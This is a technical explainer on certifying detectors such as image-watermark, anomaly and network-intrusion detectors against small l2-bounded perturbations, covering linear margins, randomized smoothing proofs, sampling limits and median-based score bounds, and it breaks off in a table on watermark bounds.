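# Certified robustness of detectors to l2-bounded perturbations: the guarantees available and their limits

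## What it means to certify a detector

A detector computes a score for an input and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Detectors are used to find watermarks in pictures, fraud in bank records, intruders in network traffic and tampered inputs. Many contain neural networks, which have a well-documented weakness in that a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the input can change the output greatly. Certified robustness is the area of machine learning that addresses this weakness with proofs. For a detector, a certificate is a proof that no change to a given input shorter than a stated length can switch the alarm on or off. Length here means ordinary Euclidean distance, or the l2 norm, and changes under a fixed length are called "l2-bounded perturbations".

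The subject began as a security question. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one family of certificates, traces it to two groups. Biggio and colleagues treated evasion of a classifier as a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Small changes to the input can also displace the boxes that an object detector draws or make an anomaly detector fail.

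### Evasion and forgery

An attacker may change an input that should raise an alarm so that it does not (evasion), or change an input that should not raise an alarm so that it does (forgery).

Watermark detectors are open to both evasion and forgery. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme that hides a string of 30 bits in every picture an image generator produces. A decoder reads 30 bits from any picture, and the score is the share that match the hidden string. With the threshold at 0.83, a picture with 25 matching bits counts as watermarked and one with 24 does not. An evader alters a generated picture until fewer than 25 bits match, so that it passes as a photograph or human-made art (the watermarking literature calls this a removal attack). A forger alters a real photograph until at least 25 bits match, so that the detector labels it synthetic.

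In anomaly detection, the designer usually has examples of normal data only. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) train a network to estimate an input's distance from the edge of the normal region, positive inside and negative outside. Reversing the sign gives an alarm score that is high for anomalies. They constrain the network so that a change of length r to an input moves its score by at most r. An attacker might alter a fraudulent payment or the image of a defective part slightly to make it look normal, but changes of length up to r can disguise only anomalies that originally scored within r of the threshold.

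Kitsune, an intrusion detector that *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses as a test case, relies on autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Its designers train them only on harmless traffic. The detector treats traffic that they reproduce badly as unfamiliar, and its score is the size of the reproduction error. To evade it, an attacker changes malicious traffic until the error drops below the threshold, while keeping the traffic harmful. *CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on traffic analysis, lists padding packets, delaying them, and inserting dummy packets as the usual methods. *BARS* also counts false alarms as a main threat, but it attributes them to training data that doesn't cover known activity well enough, so they can occur without an attacker.

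### Measuring the change

To a detector, an input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and d is its dimension. A change is another such list, δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), which the attacker adds to the input. Its l2 norm is

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²).

By convention, each pixel in an image has a value from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness) for each of the three colour channels. Jiang and colleagues use pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, so in colour d = 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has a length of 1. Shifting every value in the picture by one step of the usual 256 has a length of about 0.87, though nobody would see it. Turning a black picture white has a length of about 222. A change of a given length can therefore be one glaring dot or a faint tint over the whole picture, and an l2 certificate with a radius above 1 has to cover both.

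Network traffic features such as port numbers, byte counts and delays come in different units, so designers first rescale each one. Attackers also control some features more directly than others. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) separates the features that a remote attacker sets directly, such as the destination port or packet sizes, from those that shift only through sustained behaviour and those that the other end of the connection determines. Three public datasets contain 14, 25 and 27 directly settable features, and Li measures the length of a change over these alone. The resulting certificate covers a smaller set of changes than a certificate over all d coordinates, and it holds only if the list of features the attacker controls is correct.

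### The certified radius

A certified radius for an input is a length R such that no perturbation with l2 norm less than R changes the detector's decision on that input. Any smaller positive length is then also a certified radius. The largest certified radius is the distance from the input to the nearest point where the decision flips. A method for computing radii is sound if it never reports more than this distance, and sound methods commonly report less.

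*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey and benchmark of certification methods, distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A deterministic method never certifies an input that an attacker within the radius could flip. A probabilistic method may certify such an input, but the chance of this is no more than a small limit the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%. That chance comes from the method's random sampling and does not depend on the attacker's skill.

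### A linear detector, worked in full

The true radius can be calculated in one line for a detector whose score is a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Suppose inputs have two coordinates, the weights are w = (3, 4), and the threshold is 5. An input x then scores w·x = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The input (3, 2) scores 9 + 8 = 17, so the detector raises an alarm, and the margin, the gap between score and threshold, is 12.

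A change δ moves the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this movement is at most ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂, where the length of the weight vector is ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5. An attacker therefore needs a change of length at least 12/5 = 2.4 to use up a margin of 12.

The attacker can reach this limit, because the inequality becomes an equality when the change points along the weights. The cheapest attack runs straight against them:

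δ = −2.4 × (3/5, 4/5) = (−1.44, −1.92).

This perturbation moves the input to (1.56, 0.08), where the score is 4.68 + 0.32 = 5, exactly the threshold. Any further push in the same direction, however slight, evades the detector, and no perturbation smaller than 2.4 does, so the radius is exact.

In general, a linear detector with threshold t has the radius

R = |w·x − t| / ‖w‖₂,

and the formula covers forgery as well. The input (0, 0) scores 0 and raises no alarm. Its margin is 5 and its radius 1, and the nearest point that sets the alarm off is (0.6, 0.8). The division by ‖w‖₂ matters. Multiplying the weights and the threshold by ten leaves every decision as it was and raises the first margin from 12 to 120, yet the radius is still 2.4. A large margin is evidence of robustness only when one knows how fast the score can change.

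### Why surviving attacks is not enough

A tester who has no formula and knows only attacks that change one coordinate at a time can miss a shorter attack that works. For the input (3, 2), a single-coordinate attack needs a length of 4 on the first coordinate or 3 on the second. The tester tries every such change up to length 2.9, finds that the alarm always sounds, and reports that the detector is robust. But a diagonal change of length 2.5 against the weights lowers the score to 4.5 and evades detection. The tester missed it because the tests covered only two of infinitely many directions. With 49,152 coordinates, the untested directions are far harder to search.

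In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) describe an arms race in which each new defence seemed to meet an attack strong enough to beat it, which they say turned researchers towards proofs. In adversarial training, the best-known empirical defence, the trainer searches at each step for a damaging change to every example and teaches the model to withstand it. Brau and colleagues point out that this search only approximates the worst change, so training reduces an underestimate of the true worst-case loss. Jiang and colleagues report that a strong removal attack still erased the watermarks of an adversarially trained scheme without spoiling the images.

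Attacks are still useful because they bound the true radius from above. A successful attack of length 2.5 proves that the true radius is at most 2.5, while a sound certificate of 2 proves that it is at least 2. A failed attack gives neither bound. Li, Xie and Li likewise describe attacks as overestimating the radius and verification as underestimating it.

### Stable is not the same as correct

Suppose that the input (3, 2) was harmless traffic. The alarm is then a mistake, but its certified radius is still 2.4, because the calculation does not use the input's true label. A certificate shows that a decision is stable in a neighbourhood of the input, so a detector can miss an intrusion with high confidence and still have a large certified radius at that input. Brau and colleagues observe that certifying correctness would require the right answer to be available when the system runs, and that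 no existing method comes close to this.

Being robust is different from being certifiable. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool even when there is no way to prove it. A linear detector always has an exact certified radius, but when its margins are small the radii are small too, so the proofs cover only very small perturbations.

A certified error rate is an upper bound on a detector's error rate on labelled test data under every attack within a stated radius. Jiang and colleagues compute one rate for attacks that remove a watermark and another for attacks that forge one. For each watermarked test image, they derive a lower bound on the share of decoded bits that match the watermark after any change with l2 norm below R. The certified false negative rate is the proportion of these images whose bound falls below the detection threshold. For images without a watermark, they derive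 an upper bound on the matching share, and the certified false positive rate is the proportion whose bound reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 0.83 and the lower bound reached it for 930 of 1,000 watermarked images, the certified false negative rate would be 7%. The other 70 include images that the detector misses without any attack, images that some attack could strip of their watermark, and images that are safe but for which the proof was too weak, so the true rate under attack may be lower than 7%. The certified rate applies to new images only to the extent that they resemble the test images.

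### Two guarantees under one name

"Certified detection" has another meaning, in which the detector protects a different model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, place a detector beside a classifier, such as one that reads traffic signs for a self-driving car. When the detector raises an alarm, the system refuses to answer and does something safer, such as stopping the car. They call the detector certified at a budget ε if it raises an alarm whenever an attacker changes a clean input by at most ε and flips the classifier's answer. We call this guarantee certified attack rejection.

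The guarantee for an attack rejecter requires almost the reverse of a certified radius, which means that a detector gives the same decision on an input and on everything within that radius. An attack rejecter has to accept a clean road sign and reject an adversarial copy that may lie only ε away. If it does both, its decision on the clean sign changes within ε, so no certified radius for that decision can extend beyond ε. The guarantee does not cover altered inputs that leave the classifier's answer unchanged, so the detector may accept or reject them.

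The definition of attack rejection is also one-sided, since it limits missed attacks but not false alarms. Zhang and colleagues note that a detector that rejects every input satisfies it, despite a false positive rate of 100%. That detector also has an unlimited certified radius, because its decision never changes. Under either meaning of certification, a guarantee is therefore informative only when reported with the false positive rate on unaltered inputs.

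### What an exact answer costs

The linear formula does not carry over directly to neural networks. Most of the theory concerns networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. When each unit's state is fixed, the network is a linear function, and the formula applies within the region of input space where those states hold. But the number of possible combinations of states can double with each unit, and an exact method may have to search very many of them. Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Li, Xie and Li cite a result that approximation is also hard in the worst case, since unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the exact radius for every network.

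In one comparison, exact methods scaled only to networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images. Certification time matters as much as network size for a detector that must keep up with live traffic, and Wang and colleagues cut that time by 99% on average by giving up exactness. Two families of inexact methods scale to larger networks under the l2 norm. Randomized smoothing runs the detector on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote or a percentile of the results. Lipschitz methods bound how fast the whole network's score can change, as the number 5 did for the linear detector.

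## Certifying a yes-or-no detector by adding Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing uses only a detector's answers, so it works for a neural network of any size or design. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it as a provable defence, using the mathematics of data privacy to derive a guarantee, and Bai Li and colleagues then proved a stronger one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) found the largest l2 radius that the method can guarantee. They studied image classifiers with many classes, but the theory is simpler for a yes-or-no detector, which has only two.

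### The construction

Let f be any detector that answers either "alarm" or "no alarm". Adding an independent random number to each coordinate of an input x gives a noisy copy of x. These numbers come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, called the noise level. Let p be the probability that f raises an alarm on a noisy copy of x. The smoothed detector g decides by majority vote, raising an alarm on x when p is above one half.

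If g raises an alarm on x, its certified radius there is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25, an input that sets off the alarm on 99% of its noisy copies therefore has a certified radius of about 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The certificate applies only to g, and the original detector f may still change its answer after a much smaller perturbation.

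### The proof

Suppose an attacker adds δ to x. Noisy copies of the original input are random points X centred on x, and noisy copies of the altered input are random points Y centred on x + δ with the same spread. The detector f raises an alarm in some region S, and we know only that X lands in S with probability p. To prove the guarantee, we find the worst case, which is the region that Y is least likely to hit among all regions that X hits with probability p.

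To find it, compare how densely the two clouds of points cover a given location z. Dividing one Gaussian density by the other gives

density of Y at z / density of X at z = exp[(2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²) / 2σ²].

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the attack, and it rises with that distance. Y is therefore rarest, relative to X, on the side that the attack moves away from. This suggests the half-space

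A = {z : δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖₂Φ⁻¹(p)}.

The quantity δ·(X − x) is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖δ‖₂, so X lands in A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = p, as required.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests, shows that no other region is worse than A. Let t be the density ratio on the boundary of A, and let S be any other region that X hits with probability p. We turn A into S by removing a piece of A and adding a piece from outside it, and X must hit both pieces with the same probability m. The ratio is at most t inside A, so removing the first piece lowers the probability that Y hits the region by at most tm. The ratio is above t outside A, so adding the second piece raises that probability by at least tm. Y therefore hits S at least as often as it hits A.

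It remains to work out how often Y hits A. The quantity δ·(Y − x) has the same standard deviation as before, but its mean is now ‖δ‖₂². Hence the share of alarms among copies of the altered input is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p), which completes the proof.

The last formula also has a simpler interpretation, which Cohen and colleagues credit to Levine and colleagues and to Salman and colleagues. If we measure the vote by Φ⁻¹(p) instead of p, changing the input by a distance r changes this measure by at most r/σ. The radius is then a margin divided by a maximum rate of change, as it is for a linear detector.

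### How tight the radius is

R is the largest radius that can be certified from p alone. For any δ longer than R, the alarm region could be the half-space A, which gives the share p at x but makes the smoothed detector raise no alarm at x + δ.

For a linear detector, the certified radius is exact. For example, a detector with weights (3, 4) and threshold 5 has a true radius of 2.4 at the input (3, 2). The margin there is 12 and the noise gives the score a standard deviation of 5σ, so p = Φ(12/(5σ)) = Φ(2.4/σ), and the formula gives R = 2.4 at every noise level.

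For other detectors, R can be far smaller than the true radius. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which f raises an alarm on every number further than some distance from zero. If that distance is 0.613 and σ is 1, f raises an alarm on about 54% of the noisy copies of x = 0, which gives an R of 0.1. Moving x in either direction only increases this share, so the smoothed detector raises an alarm everywhere and its true radius is infinite. The vote at x = 0 alone isn't enough to show this.

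### Moving the vote threshold

Cohen and colleagues consider only the majority vote, but the last step of the proof works for any vote threshold θ between 0 and 1. If the smoothed detector raises an alarm when p is above θ, an input with p above θ has the evasion radius

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(θ)).

The same argument, applied to the copies that raise no alarm, gives an input with p below θ a forgery radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(θ) − Φ⁻¹(p)).

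A lower threshold makes evasion harder and forgery easier. The table shows this at σ = 0.25 for an input that should raise an alarm (p = 0.99) and a clean input (p = 0.05).

| Vote threshold θ | Evasion radius (p = 0.99) | Forgery radius (p = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

Each row adds up to 0.99 because Φ⁻¹(θ) cancels in the sum of the two formulas, so the threshold only divides a fixed total between the two kinds of attack. To increase the total, a designer has to raise σ without losing the gap between the votes, or find a base detector that separates the two inputs better under noise.

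Lowering θ also causes more false alarms on clean inputs. For example, a clean input with p = 0.2 triggers an alarm at θ = 0.1 but not at θ = 0.5. A low threshold therefore suits a detector that almost never raises an alarm on noisy copies of clean inputs, and a designer can check this on clean data before choosing θ.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly when f is a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. For a detector with vote threshold θ, their procedure becomes:

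1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies (they use 100) and guess from the result whether g raises an alarm.
2. Run f on n new copies (they use 100,000) and count the number k that agree with the guess.
3. Compute a lower bound q on the true share of agreeing copies. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the smallest share at which k or more agreements out of n would still have a probability of at least α.
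4. If the guess is "alarm" and q is above θ, report the radius σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(θ)). If the guess is "no alarm" and q is above 1 − θ, report σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(1 − θ)). Otherwise abstain.

The second batch must be new because the bound holds only if the answer is chosen before the count. The chance of a false certificate is at most α, usually 0.001.

The bound gets closer to the observed share as n grows. Suppose 99% of copies raise an alarm, with σ = 0.25, θ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. A count of 198 out of 200 certifies a radius of 0.40, 9,900 out of 10,000 certifies 0.55, and 99,000 out of 100,000 certifies 0.57. An exact calculation would give 0.58.

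Running the detector takes much less computation than certifying it. Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure takes a vote over a small number of noisy copies of the input and abstains if the result is too close. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

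They also point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the true majority, but may push the vote so close to one half that the procedure usually abstains. If the detector treats an abstention as "no alarm", the attacker has evaded it, and if it treats an abstention as an alarm, the attacker can cause false alarms. As a remedy, they suggest certifying a radius within which the vote stays some distance from the threshold. For evasion, this means using a number slightly above θ in the radius formula.

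### The ceiling on the radius

The number of noisy copies limits the certified radius, even when every copy gets the same answer. If all n copies agree, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the share q for which qⁿ = α, so q = α^(1/n). At α = 0.001, this is 0.99931 for 10,000 copies and 0.999931 for 100,000. Under majority vote, the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ with 10,000 copies or 3.8σ with 100,000. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

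For the linear detector at σ = 0.25, the input (3, 2) is almost ten standard deviations of noise away from the threshold, so every noisy copy will raise an alarm. Yet with 10,000 copies the procedure certifies a radius of only 0.80, a third of the true radius of 2.4. Lowering the vote threshold also changes the largest radius the procedure can certify. At θ = 0.1 and 10,000 copies, that radius is 4.5σ for evasion and 1.9σ for forgery.

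In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) traces the sudden drop at the end of many published robustness curves to this ceiling. He proposes a bound that uses one extra random number w between 0 and 1, and proves it is the best possible for this kind of count. When all copies agree, his bound is (α/w)^(1/n), which is always at least as large as the usual one. The gain is usually small. With w = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, the ceiling rises from 3.20σ to 3.23σ.

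*LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival family of certificates, argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates rules smoothing out for security-critical uses, and that lowering the rate takes many more copies. But cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million only reduces the largest radius that 10,000 copies can certify from 3.2σ to 3.0σ, and doubling the number of copies restores it. The objection to the amount of computation is harder to answer, since even the usual settings require thousands of runs per input.

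### More noise, less signal

Every radius formula above contains σ as a factor, but raising σ does not always increase the radius, because p also depends on σ. The noise is already much longer than the changes it protects against. On a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels, noise at σ = 0.25 has a length of about 55, while the radius for p = 0.99 is 0.58. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random change as drowning out the small deliberate one. Enough noise also hides the watermark or defect that the detector is meant to find.

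In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10. Their table gives certified accuracy, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
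| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros in the first two rows are due to the ceiling on the radius. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 copies, which limits the radius to 0.80 at σ = 0.25 and 1.60 at σ = 0.5.

No single noise level is best at every radius, but choosing σ separately for each input is unsafe because an attacker's perturbation could change the choice. Sun and colleagues therefore smooth the choice too. One smoothed model selects σ from a short list, a second classifies the input at that σ, and the smaller of their two certified radii holds for the whole system. On CIFAR-10 this took 22.6 seconds per input, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing on the same graphics card. On ImageNet it beat an earlier adaptive method at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but it did not beat a fixed σ of 0.5 over that range. At radius 0.5, for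 example, it certified 60.6%, compared with 64.4% for the fixed σ. At radius 2.0 it certified 17%, while the fixed σ certified nothing.

### Helping the detector see through noise

A network trained only on clean images usually fails on noisy ones. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), Lin, Mazumder and colleagues smoothed such a network at σ = 0.5 and got a certified accuracy of 0.8% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images, as Cohen and colleagues do, raised this to 41.4%.

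An anomaly detector trained only on clean data may classify every noisy copy of an input as abnormal. Its smoothed version then raises an alarm on every input, and this failure can look like success because the certified radii are close to the maximum.

Salman and colleagues avoided retraining the classifier by first passing each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise. The theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together are another function f. Carlini and colleagues then used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, each designed for a particular amount of noise. Carlini and colleagues picked the step that matches σ and estimated the clean image in a single pass, since running all the steps would be slow and would let errors build up.

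Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, show that the denoiser's output is the clean image plus an error equal to σ times the difference between the true noise and the model's estimate of it. At high noise levels, the classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on. Their training method searches for noise that leads to harmful denoising errors and trains the classifier to give the right answer despite them.

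### Results since 2019

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. At the time, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet images. Hedayatnia and colleagues claim that their own method is state of the art. Their comparison includes Carlini and colleagues' method, both with the classifier unmodified and with it retrained on denoised images.

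| ImageNet certified accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, unchanged classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, retrained classifier | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The rise since 2019 is too large to be chance, and Sun and colleagues got similar figures for the unchanged classifier (64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1.0). The order of the last two rows is less certain because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images, which gives their 74% a standard error of about 4 points. Every row uses the same theorem, and part of the rise comes from larger and better classifiers rather than better certification.

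On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues report 62.8% at radius 0.5 and 46.6% at radius 1.0. The first figure is slightly below the 63.4% that Salman and colleagues reached in 2019 by training the smoothed classifier on adversarial examples, without a denoiser. Denoising helps most at larger radii.

### Cutting the number of copies

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies. Using fewer copies is the simplest way to save time. Li certifies a network-intrusion detector with 200 copies at σ = 0.25, which would limit the radius to 0.46 at α = 0.001. Li found that the share of inputs that survived attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than the certified share, and takes this as a sign that the bound is conservative at 200 copies. The small sample probably explains some of the gap. But Li used attacks designed against a different model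 and counted survival only among inputs that the detector originally got right. Both choices would widen the gap at any number of copies.

Voráček's method stops sampling as soon as the answer is clear. Often the question is only whether the radius reaches some required length r, and ten noisy copies may be enough to show that it won't. With the usual bound, a tester can't keep checking the count and choose when to stop, because each check adds another chance of error. Voráček replaces that bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 1 − α, so the guarantee is as strong as before. One version updates the bound only after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and divides α among the updates. Lin and colleagues timed one of Voráček's sequences at 24.9 seconds per ImageNet image, against 123.5 for the standard procedure, with almost the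 same certified accuracy.

Lin and colleagues' own method uses no noisy copies. It treats the network as approximately linear around the input, calculates how noise would spread through this simpler function, and samples from the resulting distribution. This takes 0.7 seconds on CIFAR-10 instead of 9.8. The resulting radii are estimates, not sound certificates for the smoothed classifier, although Lin and colleagues present them as formal guarantees. For a network trained without noise, the method reports a certified accuracy of 81.1% at radius 0.5, where sampling gave 0.8%. Sampling with 100,000 copies estimates the vote very accurately, so the method must be overstating p for most images. The likely cause is the linear approximation, which holds for small changes, while noise at σ = 0.5 has a length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. Lin and colleagues prove an error bound only for a later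 step.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) does the sampling in advance. It runs the standard procedure on the training images and trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote from the clean input in one pass. It then measures how far the surrogate overestimates the vote on a separate set of images, and subtracts a safety margin from all later predictions. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate certified 70.3% of images at a radius above zero, against 70.9% for sampling with 10,000 copies. The computation saved exceeds the computation spent on preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 inputs.

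The guarantee is weaker than the one it replaces. The main results allow a 25% failure probability for both the surrogate and sampling, though Park and colleagues also test levels down to 1%. More importantly for a detector, the safety margin is valid only if new inputs come from the same source as the images used to set it, and an attacker's input does not. The certified radius also describes the smoothed classifier, while the system in use returns the surrogate's answer. If an input is altered within that radius, the smoothed classifier would still give the original answer, but the surrogate is not guaranteed to.

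## Certifying a detection score and its threshold

Smoothing a detector's yes-or-no answer discards the score behind it, and each certificate holds for only one threshold. A certificate for the score gives an interval that contains the smoothed score for every perturbation with l2 norm below R, and a designer can compare this interval with any threshold. The same method works for outputs that have no threshold, such as the edges of an object detector's bounding box.

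### Why averaging the score fails

A score can be smoothed by averaging it over noisy copies of the input, but a few extreme scores can control the average. Suppose a score is one million in a small region and 0 everywhere else, and one noisy copy in a million lands in that region. The average is then 1. By the argument behind the smoothing theorem, a change of length σ to the input can raise the chance of landing there to about 87 in a million, which raises the average to about 87. If the score in the region is a trillion and one copy in a trillion lands there, the average is still 1, but a change of the same length can raise it to about 800. Rarer regions with higher scores can make the increase arbitrarily large, and a sample of 10,000 copies would almost certainly miss them.

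Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, show what can be saved when the score has a known minimum l and maximum u. If the average is G, no change shorter than R can push it below

l + (u − l)Φ(Φ⁻¹((G − l)/(u − l)) − R/σ),

and a plus sign before R/σ gives the upper limit. This bound is often weak because it uses only the average and ignores how closely the scores agree. For example, suppose every noisy copy of a watermarked picture matches 27 of the 30 hidden bits, a score of 0.9. At R = σ, the formula guarantees an average of only 0.61, well below a threshold of 0.83.

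Chiang and colleagues therefore replace the average with the median. The standard comparison, given in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022), is that changing a single value in a set can move its mean by any amount, while moving its median arbitrarily far requires changing half the values.

### The percentile bounds

The smoothed score of x is the median score over its noisy copies. If x changes by less than R in l2 norm, its smoothed score stays between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) percentiles of the scores on noisy copies of the original x.

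| Length of change R | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 30.9th percentile | 69.1st percentile |
| σ | 15.9th percentile | 84.1st percentile |
| 2σ | 2.3rd percentile | 97.7th percentile |
| 3σ | 0.13th percentile | 99.87th percentile |

The proof turns the score back into a yes-or-no detector. Take R = σ and let y be the 15.9th percentile of the scores of the noisy copies of x. The detector answers yes when a copy scores y or less, so its vote is p = 0.159 and Φ⁻¹(p) = −1. A change to x shorter than σ moves Φ⁻¹(p) by less than 1, so Φ⁻¹(p) stays below 0 and the vote stays below one half. Fewer than half of the noisy copies of the altered input therefore score y or less, so their median score is above y. A symmetric argument gives the upper bound.

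These bounds are exact for the linear detector with weights (3, 4). At the input (3, 2), the median score is 17 and the 15.9th percentile is one standard deviation lower, at 17 − 5σ. This is also the lowest score that a change of length σ can produce. For other detectors, the width of the interval depends on how much the scores of the noisy copies vary.

The median score reaches a threshold when at least half of the noisy copies have scores that reach it, so at a fixed threshold the certified radius is the same as under majority vote. Any other percentile corresponds to a different required share of votes. With a percentile, however, the same batch of scores can be used for every detection threshold.

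In practice, the tester sorts the scores of n noisy copies and takes the one ranked slightly further out than the percentile, to allow for sampling error. With 10,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the lower bound at R = σ is about the 1,475th lowest score, whereas the percentile itself falls at the 1,587th. The bound is about the 183rd lowest score at 2σ and the 4th lowest at 3σ. Beyond 3.2σ, even the lowest score isn't far enough out to serve as the bound. The same sampling limit applies to majority votes.

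The method needs only the detector's scores. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) applies it to programs that rate image quality, where the smoothed rating must stay accurate as well as stable.

### Three ways to smooth a watermark decoder

Jiang and colleagues certify a watermark detector that flags a picture when at least 25 bits of a hidden 30-bit string match. The detector is built on HiDDeN, which uses one neural network to hide the string in a picture and another to read it back. For each of three image generators (Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E), Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 of its pictures and tested on 1,000 others, plus 1,000 images without a watermark. To certify a picture, they decoded 10,000 noisy copies of it at σ = 0.1 and allowed a failure probability of 0.001.

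Jiang and colleagues compared three ways of combining the 10,000 decoded strings. Bit-by-bit smoothing takes a majority vote on each of the 30 bits, and each bit gets its own certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p). For a lower bound on the score at radius R, they count only the correct bits whose radius is at least R. For an upper bound, they assume an attacker can correct every wrong bit whose radius is less than R.

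Multi-label smoothing treats the string as a set of positions that hold a 1. On each noisy copy the decoder picks the positions most likely to hold a 1, and the smoothed decoder keeps those it picked most often. A theorem about classifiers with several labels then gives the number e of true positions that survive any change shorter than R. If the string has a ones and the smoothed decoder returns k positions, the score is at least

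1 − (a + k − 2e)/30.

For example, suppose a and k are both 15 and e is 13. The decoder may miss two of the true ones and output two ones where zeros belong, so at most 4 bits are wrong and the score is at least 0.87.

Regression smoothing skips the decoded string. It computes the score of each noisy copy, takes the median, and applies the percentile bounds.

On the Stable Diffusion pictures, regression smoothing had the lowest certified error rates against both removal and forgery. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to correlations between bits, which the other two methods use less well. Suppose, as an extreme example, that every noisy copy has exactly three of its 30 bits wrong, but different ones each time. Each bit is then right in 90% of copies and has a radius of 1.28σ. For larger perturbations, bit-by-bit smoothing guarantees nothing, because it allows for an attacker who breaks all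 30 bits at once. Under regression smoothing, every copy scores 0.9, so every percentile is 0.9 and the certificate extends to the sampling ceiling of 3.2σ.

But the advantage depends on the decoder. Suppose instead that 80% of the noisy copies decode perfectly and the rest give random strings. Each bit is again correct in 90% of copies, so bit-by-bit smoothing guarantees a perfect score up to 1.28σ. Regression smoothing can guarantee the threshold only up to about 0.84σ, because beyond that radius the relevant percentile falls among the copies that give random strings. The result for HiDDeN suggests that noise usually damages a few scattered bits rather than the whole string.

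### One interval for removal and forgery

The same calculation covers both attacks on a watermark, because the lower end of the interval limits removal and the upper end limits forgery. The table gives made-up values for two pictures at σ = 0.1, in matching bits out of 30.

| Picture | Median | Bound at R = 0.1 | Bound at R = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked (lower bound) | 28 | 26 | 24 |
| Unmarked (upper bound) | 16 | 19 | 22 |

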